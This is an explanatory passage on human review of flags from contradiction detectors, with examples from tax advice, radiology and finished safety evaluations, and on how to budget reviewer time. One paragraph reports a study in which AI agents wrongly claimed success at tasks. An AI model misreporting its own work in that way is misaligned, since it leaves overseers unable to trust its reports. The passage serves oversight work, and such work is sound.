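Sadowski and Chudziak's tax check could reasonably be used to block answers. They withheld an answer whenever the model reported a contradiction, which raised the share of contradictory cases that got no answer to between 70% and 83% and lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The taxpayer can usually settle the matter by saying which fact is right, so a false flag leads to one unnecessary question. The check would be useless if it also blocked cases labelled as missing information,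 because the models gave that label to 80% of the original cases.

Conflicts that depend on interpretation should go to a person, with both passages attached, much as Wikipedia editors saw the evidence for each suspected conflict. Wang and colleagues recommend this division for radiology, where a wrong side or unit could trigger an automatic alert, while an apparent contradiction between findings and conclusion would prompt a radiologist to look again. A person should also check scores close to the threshold if they change from one run to the next. In a safety evaluation that has already finished, a flag can't block anything, so it should lead someone to read the transcript before drawing conclusions from the reasoning in it.

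Reviewers have limited time, and they learn to ignore flags when too many are false alarms. One solution is to send them only a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on AI agents that wrongly reported success. Reviewing the top 10% of reports would have uncovered 72% of the false ones, and half the flags would have been false alarms. Those figures imply that about 7% of all the reports were false. If only 2% had been false, at most a fifth of the flags could have been right, even with a perfect detector, because the rest would have had to go to accurate reports.

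Reviewers should also read some of the transcripts that the detector didn't flag, since any conflicts it missed will be among them. This takes a lot of reading. In the worked example, four conflicts remain among about 955 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 64% of the time.
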